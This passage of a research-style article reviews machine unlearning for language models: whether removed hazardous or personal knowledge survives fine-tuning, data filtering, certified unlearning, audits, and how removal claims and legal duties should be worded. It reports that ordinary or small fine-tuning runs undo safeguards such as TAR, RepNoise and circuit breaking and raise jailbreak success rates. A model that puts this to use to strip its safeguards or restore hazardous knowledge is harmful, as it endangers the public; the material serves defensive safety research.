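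Qi and colleagues also got different results when they used standard training software or slightly different settings. Changing the question format and grading written answers raised an earlier TAR checkpoint's accuracy from about 25% to more than 45% without any fine-tuning. The later checkpoint no longer had this weakness but had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

That side effect may be common. McKinney and colleagues write that methods for protecting open weights against fine-tuning attacks typically also damage knowledge the developer wanted to keep.

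Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo these protections, so it could happen by accident. Fine-tuning on TAR's own retain set restored most of the model's accuracy on hazardous biology. RepNoise, a method that pushes representations of harmful requests towards noise, largely lost its effect after training on 100 harmless examples. Qi and colleagues conclude that neither method had removed the information.

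These results seem to conflict with the score of 0.70 that Wang and colleagues reported for TAR. One possible reason is that mathematics problems and film reviews are less similar to hazardous biology than a retain set chosen to mark the edge of the subject is. The two groups may also have tested different TAR models. Either way, matching TAR on six tasks doesn't show that invariant unlearning would pass the tests that TAR failed.

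Later work has answered only part of the objection. Wang and colleagues used six kinds of ordinary data, a better sample of accidents, but their main tables give one score per dataset without a range over random seeds. Casper and colleagues report that papers proposing defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers tested such defences, they found resistance to only around several hundred steps at best. Methods that survived longer tended to seriously damage general knowledge and fluency.

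Qi and colleagues think a safeguard can be useful without stopping every attack, and they count protection against harmless fine-tuning as progress. They compare the problem to certifying safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, which is a narrow claim that a buyer can understand and a laboratory can test.

### Never training on the material

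A developer can avoid unlearning by filtering the material out of the pre-training data. When the material is a whole subject, the resulting model is close to one retrained without any data on that subject, except that the filter will miss some documents and remove some harmless ones.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They listed terms from the WMDP biology papers and flagged every document containing at least two of them, about 8.4% of the pre-training documents. Their strong filter removed every flagged document. A weaker version added a classifier in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that looked harmless.

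They then tested how the filtered models responded to two kinds of later training:

- **Ordinary text:** The models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change after long fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pre-training that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text.
- **Hazardous subject matter:** The filtered models showed substantial resistance to up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of biology papers. O'Brien and colleagues put this at more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after pre-training.

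Models trained on filtered data showed no loss of unrelated abilities on standard benchmarks. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, but that figure understates the computation needed by a developer who already has a finished model, because they would have to repeat pre-training. By comparison, invariant unlearning of an 8-billion-parameter model took two hours.

After release, a filtered model can still use hazardous information that a user or search tool supplies, and no combination of defences in the study withstood every test. O'Brien and colleagues also say that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning isn't much work for someone who already has the equipment. They think good training data may be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

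Later studies have tried to make filtering more precise and more durable. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares dropping whole documents with removing only the unwanted tokens and with loss masking, which keeps those tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter the data and also apply gradient ascent to the unwanted subject at intervals during pre-training.

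The table shows how much more fine-tuning on the unwanted subject each approach required before the model caught up with an unfiltered one.

| Study | Model size | Approach | Compared with | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shaping capabilities* | 1.8B | Removing documents | RMU | 1.5 times as many |
| *Shaping capabilities* | 1.8B | Loss masking | RMU | 3 times as many |
| *Shaping capabilities* | 1.8B | Removing tokens | RMU | 13 times as many |
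| Glarou and Jaggi | 1B | Filtering plus gradient ascent | Filtering alone | More than 20 times as many |

These multiples can't be combined into one ranking because the two studies had different baselines. The figure of 1.5 for document filtering is far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The subjects, models and ways of measuring recovery all differed, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) says that filtering takes "orders of magnitude" more fine-tuning compute to undo than methods applied after pre-training, which is too strong as a general statement.

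In the token-level study, larger models needed proportionally less fine-tuning to catch up under every approach, but RMU weakened faster with size than filtering did. Glarou and Jaggi found that larger models offered a better trade-off between resistance and performance on the data they were meant to keep.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) seriously challenge the usual explanation in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They prove that a model's lack of information at release can't by itself guarantee slow relearning, because the speed also depends on how the model responds to training. In experiments on the *Deep Ignorance* models, the filtered model's advantage could shrink or reverse without any change in what either model could answer at release.

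Those experiments were small, with three random seeds and about 300 updates. In the comparison where the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on training questions, it scored 54% on new questions against the unfiltered model's 60%, though the spread between runs was large enough to explain that gap. The study gives good reason not to treat filtering as a guarantee against attackers, but it doesn't overturn the Wikipedia result, which is more relevant to accidental reversal.

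Filtering also requires knowing what to exclude before training starts, but deletion requests and copyright disputes usually arrive later. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering appears to work better for whole scientific domains than for niche topics or behaviour such as toxicity, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective.

### Testing before release

Casper and colleagues recommend that developers evaluate an open-weight model both in its original form and after the kinds of changes users could make to it. The technical reports for most leading open-weight models contain no tests of modified versions. The researchers found published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release for only one leading model, gpt-oss.

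Modifications to consider include fine-tuning, pruning, merging, quantisation, model editing and changes to internal activations. No standard test covers all of these, and researchers measure resistance in different units, including steps, tokens, computing time and human effort. A developer should therefore report resistance in several of these units. Casper and colleagues note that running thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a high step count alone can be falsely reassuring.

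For an unlearned model, the results above suggest three additions to the usual tests on ordinary data:

1. Fine-tune on harmless text close to the removed subject, such as the retain set that exposed TAR's weakness.
2. Report the worst result across random seeds as well as the average.
3. Give the weights to an independent team under controlled access, and let it choose its own tests.

A separate team should test the unlearning because developers tend to test the changes they designed their method to resist. For hazardous knowledge, the team needs secure facilities, and the developer should publish the team's conclusions without instructions for repeating a successful attack.

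Casper and colleagues also recommend releasing a model in stages. The developer can first give access to a small group or offer hosted fine-tuning while it still holds the weights. With customers' agreement, it could run the removal test on the models they produce. This would show how often customers' fine-tuning undoes the removal, which experiments on public datasets can't show. But hosted customers may differ from the people who later download the model, and the developer will still have to fix the model if any knowledge returns during the trial.

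A developer can release some of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own server, but this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden layers. Encrypting the model so that it can run without revealing its weights currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters.

### Choosing whether to release

The decision to release weights depends on what would happen if fine-tuning restored the removed material. If a few fine-tuned copies can recount a novel's plot again, the harm is limited, and a developer may only need to consider average results. With dangerous biology, a single capable attacker can cause harm, so the developer also needs good results in the worst case.

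| Evidence | Decision it supports |
|---|---|
| The removal holds in every ordinary fine-tuning run, on nearby harmless data and after compression. For hazardous material, independent testers also find that recovering it takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never learned it. | Release the weights |
| The removal fails after ordinary fine-tuning, or holds only because unlearning has damaged the model. | Try a different removal method, or filter the data before the next pre-training run |
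| The removal fails after further training, but the provider can detect this and repair the model without spoiling the customer's task. | Offer the model through hosting only |

If a developer allowed forget quality to fall by at most 5 points after ordinary fine-tuning, the invariant RMU version of Zephyr would pass on average, with a fall of 3 points, but fail on film reviews, where it fell by 6. The invariant NPO version of Llama would pass on all six tasks. Its largest measured fall was 4 points, although the true fall could exceed the limit because of sampling error. Neither result would justify releasing a model that once had hazardous knowledge, because fine-tuning on 60 passages from the forget set noticeably weakened Zephyr's unlearning, and Wang and colleagues did not report that test for Llama.

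K-FADE is a natural candidate only for hosted models. McKinney and colleagues do not claim that it resists fine-tuning attacks, but a provider can reapply the K-FADE update after a customer fine-tunes the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights does not have to reapply it.

If the developer has already published the original weights, releasing an unlearned version won't take the knowledge away from anyone who has a copy of the original. The unlearned version may still help people who want a model without that knowledge, provided they test it again after their own training. If the original weights are still private, the developer should keep those weights and the unlearning update secret.

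Where the evidence is incomplete, hosting first is usually the safer choice, because a developer can publish weights later but can't withdraw them.

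## What a removal claim may promise

A developer that hosts or releases an unlearned model usually has to tell someone what it removed, such as a customer, a regulator, a rights holder or the person who asked for a deletion. "We removed this" can mean any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it promises | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint claim | One named set of weights passes named tests | Test results for those weights |
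| Range claim | The model still passes after stated kinds and amounts of further training | Test results after that training |
| Statistical claim | The weights are statistically close to those of a model that never saw the forget set | A mathematical proof about the unlearning procedure |

A checkpoint claim about the RMU version of Zephyr would have been true, but a range claim that included fine-tuning on school mathematics would have been false. Only a statistical claim covers later training that nobody has tested.

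### A guarantee that carries over to later training

Certified unlearning is the branch of the field that tries to prove statistical claims. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, give a definition that combines several earlier ones. Let U be the unlearned weights and R the weights of a reference model that never saw the forget set. Both are random, because training involves random choices such as the order of the data. A procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible weights,

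Pr[U in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R in S] + δ

Pr[R in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U in S] + δ

When ε and δ are both zero, the unlearned model has the same distribution as the reference. Koloskova and colleagues use ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 in their experiments. Since e is about 2.72, an outcome with a 1% chance under the reference has at most about a 2.7% chance under the unlearned model. If S is the set of all weights that reproduce someone's deleted address, the definition limits how much more likely the unlearned model is than the reference to reproduce that address.

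*Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) uses the retrained model itself as the reference. Koloskova and colleagues mostly use a retrained model that has then gone through the same unlearning procedure. Neither model ever saw the forget set.

The guarantee survives later training because of the post-processing property. Let F be any later training that doesn't use the forget set, and fix its data and random choices for the moment. F then turns each starting set of weights into one final set. For any collection T of final weights, let S contain all the starting weights that F turns into members of T. Then

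Pr[F(U) in T] = Pr[U in S]

≤ e^ε × Pr[R in S] + δ

= e^ε × Pr[F(R) in T] + δ

The second inequality follows in the same way. If F makes random choices of its own, the bound holds for each choice and therefore for their average. The values of ε and δ get no worse however long the training lasts, and nobody has to predict which dataset a customer will use. The same argument covers quantisation, pruning and merging with a model that was never trained on the deleted data.

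The proof fails if the deleted data gets back into the model by another route. Training on text generated by the original model or merging with an older checkpoint could do this. The proof also fails if someone chooses the later data by looking at the deleted records, because F then depends on the forget set.

*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) describes a related method that generates a privacy-protected version of the dataset before any training starts. After unlearning, forgotten records can influence a released model only through this protected version. Because of the post-processing property, the protection still holds after further training and fine-tuning on retained data. A developer can't add this protection to a model that has already trained on the raw records.

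Even a perfect statistical claim doesn't promise that the model will never produce the removed content. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because its training data includes people's own photographs of the character. Likewise, a model retrained without one person's phone number could produce that number from what it had learned about others. The claim guarantees only that later training will restore little more than the reference model would learn or infer from the same training.

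### How far certified unlearning reaches today

Koloskova and colleagues achieve their guarantee by fine-tuning the original model on the retain set, capping the size of each gradient and adding random noise to the weights at every step. Once the noise has brought ε and δ down to the target, they continue with ordinary fine-tuning to repair the model. They can drop the noise at that point because of the post-processing property.

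They tested this on networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, using a random tenth of the data as the forget set. The larger network, which classified CIFAR-10 images, reached 50% accuracy in 23 epochs, compared with 30 for retraining from scratch. In one run, the noise first drove accuracy almost to zero, but the model recovered quickly. They also certified a small network placed on top of a frozen image model pretrained on public data. On CIFAR-100, this network reached 60% accuracy in 32 epochs, only two fewer than retraining.

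Koloskova and colleagues warn that very large models will be harder. A calculation with the simplest certified method, which adds noise to the finished weights once, shows why. If C is the largest permitted length of the whole weight vector, the method needs

noise per weight = C × √(8 × ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With the settings above, the noise is about 9.7C per weight. Its total length grows with the square root of the number of weights, reaching about 1,400 times C for a network with 20,000 weights and about 800,000 times C for one with 7 billion. The weights have a total length of at most C. Noisy fine-tuning needs less noise per step, but nobody in these studies has made it work on a full language model.

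An unlearning certificate in work that involves a language model may not cover the language model itself. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) certifies a yes-or-no classifier with 3,073 dimensions that takes the internal representations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as input. The language model stays frozen, so the certificate covers the classifier but none of the language model's 3 billion weights.

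*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) proves that if an unlearning method applied after training has a guarantee that holds for every possible training algorithm, it can do no better than retraining, because it makes no material use of the trained model. Koloskova and colleagues' guarantee holds for any training algorithm, so the time their method saves probably comes from the slack that ε = 1 allows, and a stricter guarantee would reduce that saving.

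Exact deletion is possible if the developer prepares for it before training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls exact unlearning computationally infeasible for large language models, but *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) achieved a version of it on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Its training system logs the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, and saves checkpoints. After a request to delete a record, the system returns to a checkpoint from before that record first appeared and repeats the rest of the run with an empty slot in its place.

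The result matched a separate run without the deleted data in every bit. This held for all 2,775,208,960 numbers in Pythia 2.8B after deleting a random 5% of the examples, and for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct after deleting 400 of the 4,000 TOFU examples. Identical models stay identical if they get the same later training on the same system, so the deleted examples can't come back from traces in the weights.

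How much of the run must be repeated depends on where the deleted records fall. If n records each appear once at a random point, the earliest appears on average 1/(n + 1) of the way through the run. Deleting one record therefore means repeating half the run on average, and deleting nine means repeating 90%. The experiments also recorded only a stage of further training on existing models, each on a single GPU. They don't show how to remove a record from the original pre-training, or from a finished model whose developer kept no such log.

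For most large language models in use, a developer can support a statistical claim of removal only by retraining the model without the data. Filtering a hazardous subject out of the pre-training data comes close to this.

### What a provider can show the person who asked

Someone who requests a deletion usually has no way to check a proof or inspect a training log. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, ask what evidence a provider could offer. They compare how probable the original and unlearned models find each token of a response:

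gap = average of [log(original probability) − log(unlearned probability)]

If unlearning makes every token ten times less probable, the gap is about 2.3. A provider can call a model auditable if this gap separates the deleted data from the retained data. Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU for auditability and three other properties: how well the model forgets, how well it performs on the retain set, and whether an outsider can tell from its answers which data was deleted. Eight methods were auditable, but none passed all four tests. The only method that did well enough on the retain set gave outsiders clues about the deletions.

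The proposed remedy has two parts. First, additional training widens the gap for deleted data until each token is, on average, about 400 times less probable than before. Second, when a user asks a question, the original model drafts an answer, and the system rejects the draft if its gap is too large. This improved the average score on all four tests.

However, the remedy also shows why a good audit score is weak evidence of removal. The provider trains the model directly on the score it will later present as evidence, while the original model, with the deleted data still in its weights, still generates the answers. The remedy is an output filter, but a user who hears only that the audit "passed" could easily believe that the provider had stopped using a model trained on their data. The score also compares two specific sets of weights, so the provider must recompute it whenever either set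 changes.

Abdullah X notes a more basic limit: nobody can prove from a model's weights alone that a record never influenced them. Evidence for a statistical claim has to concern the procedure, such as which data went into the run and which checkpoint it started from. A low test score can support a checkpoint claim but can't establish a statistical one.

### Should the claim end when the weights change?

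The argument for limiting a removal claim to unchanged weights is that most methods don't support a broader claim. Standard unlearning often fails after a few hundred ordinary fine-tuning updates, and developers can't predict from a dataset's topic whether training on it will undo the unlearning. The limit is also easy to enforce, because a developer can publish a hash of the weights file (a short code that changes if the file does) and anyone can use it to check whether their copy is the one that passed testing.

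Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) accept this limit for their own method in *Exclusive Unlearning*. They choose one field to keep, such as medicine, and try to make the model forget everything else, rather than listing what it should forget. The model generates varied text, and training pushes its predictions on that text towards giving every token the same probability. Ordinary training on medical data preserves the model's medical knowledge. If a prompt then produces nearly uniform predictions, the system returns a fixed refusal.

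Before further training, the method cut the share of jailbreak attacks that succeeded on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 52.5% to 0.0% on one set and from 51.1% to 0.3% on another. Sasaki and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on just 400 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and the success rate rose to about 40%. They infer that the harmful abilities were suppressed but not fully erased, and recommend the method for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards.

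The 40% figure is less precise than it looks because Sasaki and colleagues don't name the model or test set behind it, or give a figure for the original model after training on the same 400 examples. Even without unlearning, training the same Llama model on medical data alone raised the success rate of plain harmful questions from 7% to 16%. This method also tries to make a model forget general instructions, so training on Alpaca may have directly retaught some of them. Still, a rise from almost nothing to 40% is large enough to justify Sasaki and colleagues' restriction.

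A removal claim that ends at the first update can promise almost nothing for open-weight models, because people download them partly to change them. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful changes more difficult. Such a claim doesn't cover many of the copies that people will actually run, and the developer knows this when publishing it.

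The restriction is also too generous to a developer that changes its own model. Someone who asked for a deletion in March gets little from a promise that expires with an update in April. The developer chose to make the update and could have tested the result. A hosting service is in a similar position because it sells the fine-tuning after which the claim no longer applies.

A range claim is a middle option, in which the developer states which further training it tested. The claim no longer applies to a copy trained beyond that range. The knowledge may still be gone from such a copy, but nobody has shown that it is. The invariant version of RMU could support a modest range claim, since most of its removal lasted through fine-tuning on six ordinary tasks.

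A removal claim has to cover a narrow range of fine-tuning to be true. "Short classification tasks" is too broad, because the MUSE news model responded very differently to film reviews and pronoun puzzles. A developer should list the exact datasets, the number of updates, the learning rate, whether it trained all the weights or an adapter, and how many random seeds it used. It should also report the worst score at any point in training.

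A few passing datasets also say little about the next one. Suppose a provider picks n fine-tuning jobs at random from those its customers run, and every resulting model passes. With 95% confidence, the share of all such jobs that would fail is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Jobs tested, all passing | Largest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Six public benchmarks aren't a random sample, so even 39% is optimistic for them. A hosting provider could randomly sample its customers' jobs, but a developer that releases weights never sees most of the jobs it would need to sample, so its range claim can describe only the runs it tried.

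The right limit on a removal claim therefore depends on who can test later versions of the model. A developer or hosting provider can restrict each claim to one checkpoint if it promises to test every later version it serves. A developer that releases open weights cannot make that promise, so it should publish a range claim and give users the means to repeat the test. If the test questions are too sensitive to publish, a trusted laboratory could run the test on request.

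### What the law asks for

Legal duties don't correspond exactly to any of the three claims. Bogen and colleagues argue that "unlearning" now covers two separate goals. Removal takes away the influence of particular training data, while suppression makes certain outputs less likely. Suppressing outputs would probably not satisfy a law that required the removal of a piece of training data. If a company used someone's data without consent, its model may be unlawful even if it never mentions that person.

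The best-known duty is Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. Bogen and colleagues say it is still debated whether this right extends to models trained on the data, although researchers often assume that it does. Bogen and colleagues also describe a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain links from search results in EU countries, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. Because that ruling concerned a search engine, it shows only that European law has sometimes accepted suppression.

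Bogen and colleagues expect that suppression in a generative model would be held to a standard of reasonable or proportionate effort, which would depend partly on how hard the information is to extract. They add that it could matter whether exposing the information required unusual, adversarial use. A company that sells fine-tuning or publishes weights can hardly call the cause unusual if fine-tuning on an ordinary mathematics dataset brings back someone's personal data. That last point is an inference from their argument, not a rule set by any court.

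Barez and colleagues describe a further mismatch between legal frameworks, which treat deletion as a yes-or-no matter, and models, where removal is a matter of degree. They still consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning, since the data to remove is specific. Bogen and colleagues are more doubtful about this use. A deletion request may cover photographs with other people in the background, and a company may be unable to find every copy in a huge dataset. California's privacy regulators also treat inferred facts as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile, so even retraining without someone's records might not settle a complaint about what the model can infer.

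In copyright cases, US courts ask whether a work is "substantially similar" to a protected one, and Bogen and colleagues stress that no formula can decide this. A developer can report that a model no longer completes any of 1,000 passages from a novel, but shouldn't say that the model can't infringe the novel's copyright.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified dataset, judged against a model retrained without that data. Removing knowledge of a subject or teaching a model to refuse would go by other names, such as suppression or editing. This would clear up part of the confusion and make removal claims more honest. A developer can adopt the distinction now by writing "suppressed" where it hasn't matched a retrained model. But a customer can't tell from that word whether the suppression will survive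 fine-tuning, so the claim still has to cover that separately.

Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in different countries, which makes it difficult to determine who is accountable for harm. A developer with users in the EU should take legal advice on the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models and on the EU rules for companies that modify general-purpose models. It shouldn't assume that responsibility passes to whoever fine-tuned the model last, and the removal claim should state who will test each changed copy.

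### Sample claims

The claims below are illustrative. All the names, dates and figures are invented, and none of the wording is legal advice.

**The developer's own later training, after a deletion request**

> On 3 March we deleted your record from our training data. We also changed model M-4 so that it no longer gave the right answer to any of the 20 questions we asked about you. Its weights may still contain traces of the record. With your permission, we keep those questions under restricted access and ask them again before we release any later version. If a version fails, we will not release it until we have corrected it. We will train our next base model without your record.

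With this wording, the developer promises to act after every update, which it can do, rather than promising a permanent result, which it can't yet guarantee. The person can see from the statement about traces that the material is being suppressed until the next base model arrives.

**Customer fine-tuning on a hosted service**

> Base model B-7 scored 31% on our test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. That result does not apply to your fine-tuned model, C-1182, which we tested with its adapter attached on 12 May. It scored 33%. These scores do not show that the knowledge is absent from the weights. We will test your model again before we serve any version with different weights, and we will tell you if we need to make a repair that could affect your task.

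The customer gets a checkpoint claim about the model it uses, which a result for the base model alone couldn't provide.

**Open-weight release**

> The released file, identified by the hash below, scored 31% on our test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. We fine-tuned it on the eight datasets listed, for up to 2,000 updates each and with five random seeds. The highest score at any checkpoint was 36%. The released file scored 32% after 4-bit rounding with the listed settings. Training on biology papers raised the score to 58%. We make no claim about copies changed in any other way. Anyone who changes the model should run the enclosed test before repeating this claim.

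The claim should include the 58% figure even though it makes the model look worse. Someone who plans to build a biology tutor needs it more than the other figures, and without it they could conclude from the eight passing datasets that their own training would be safe.
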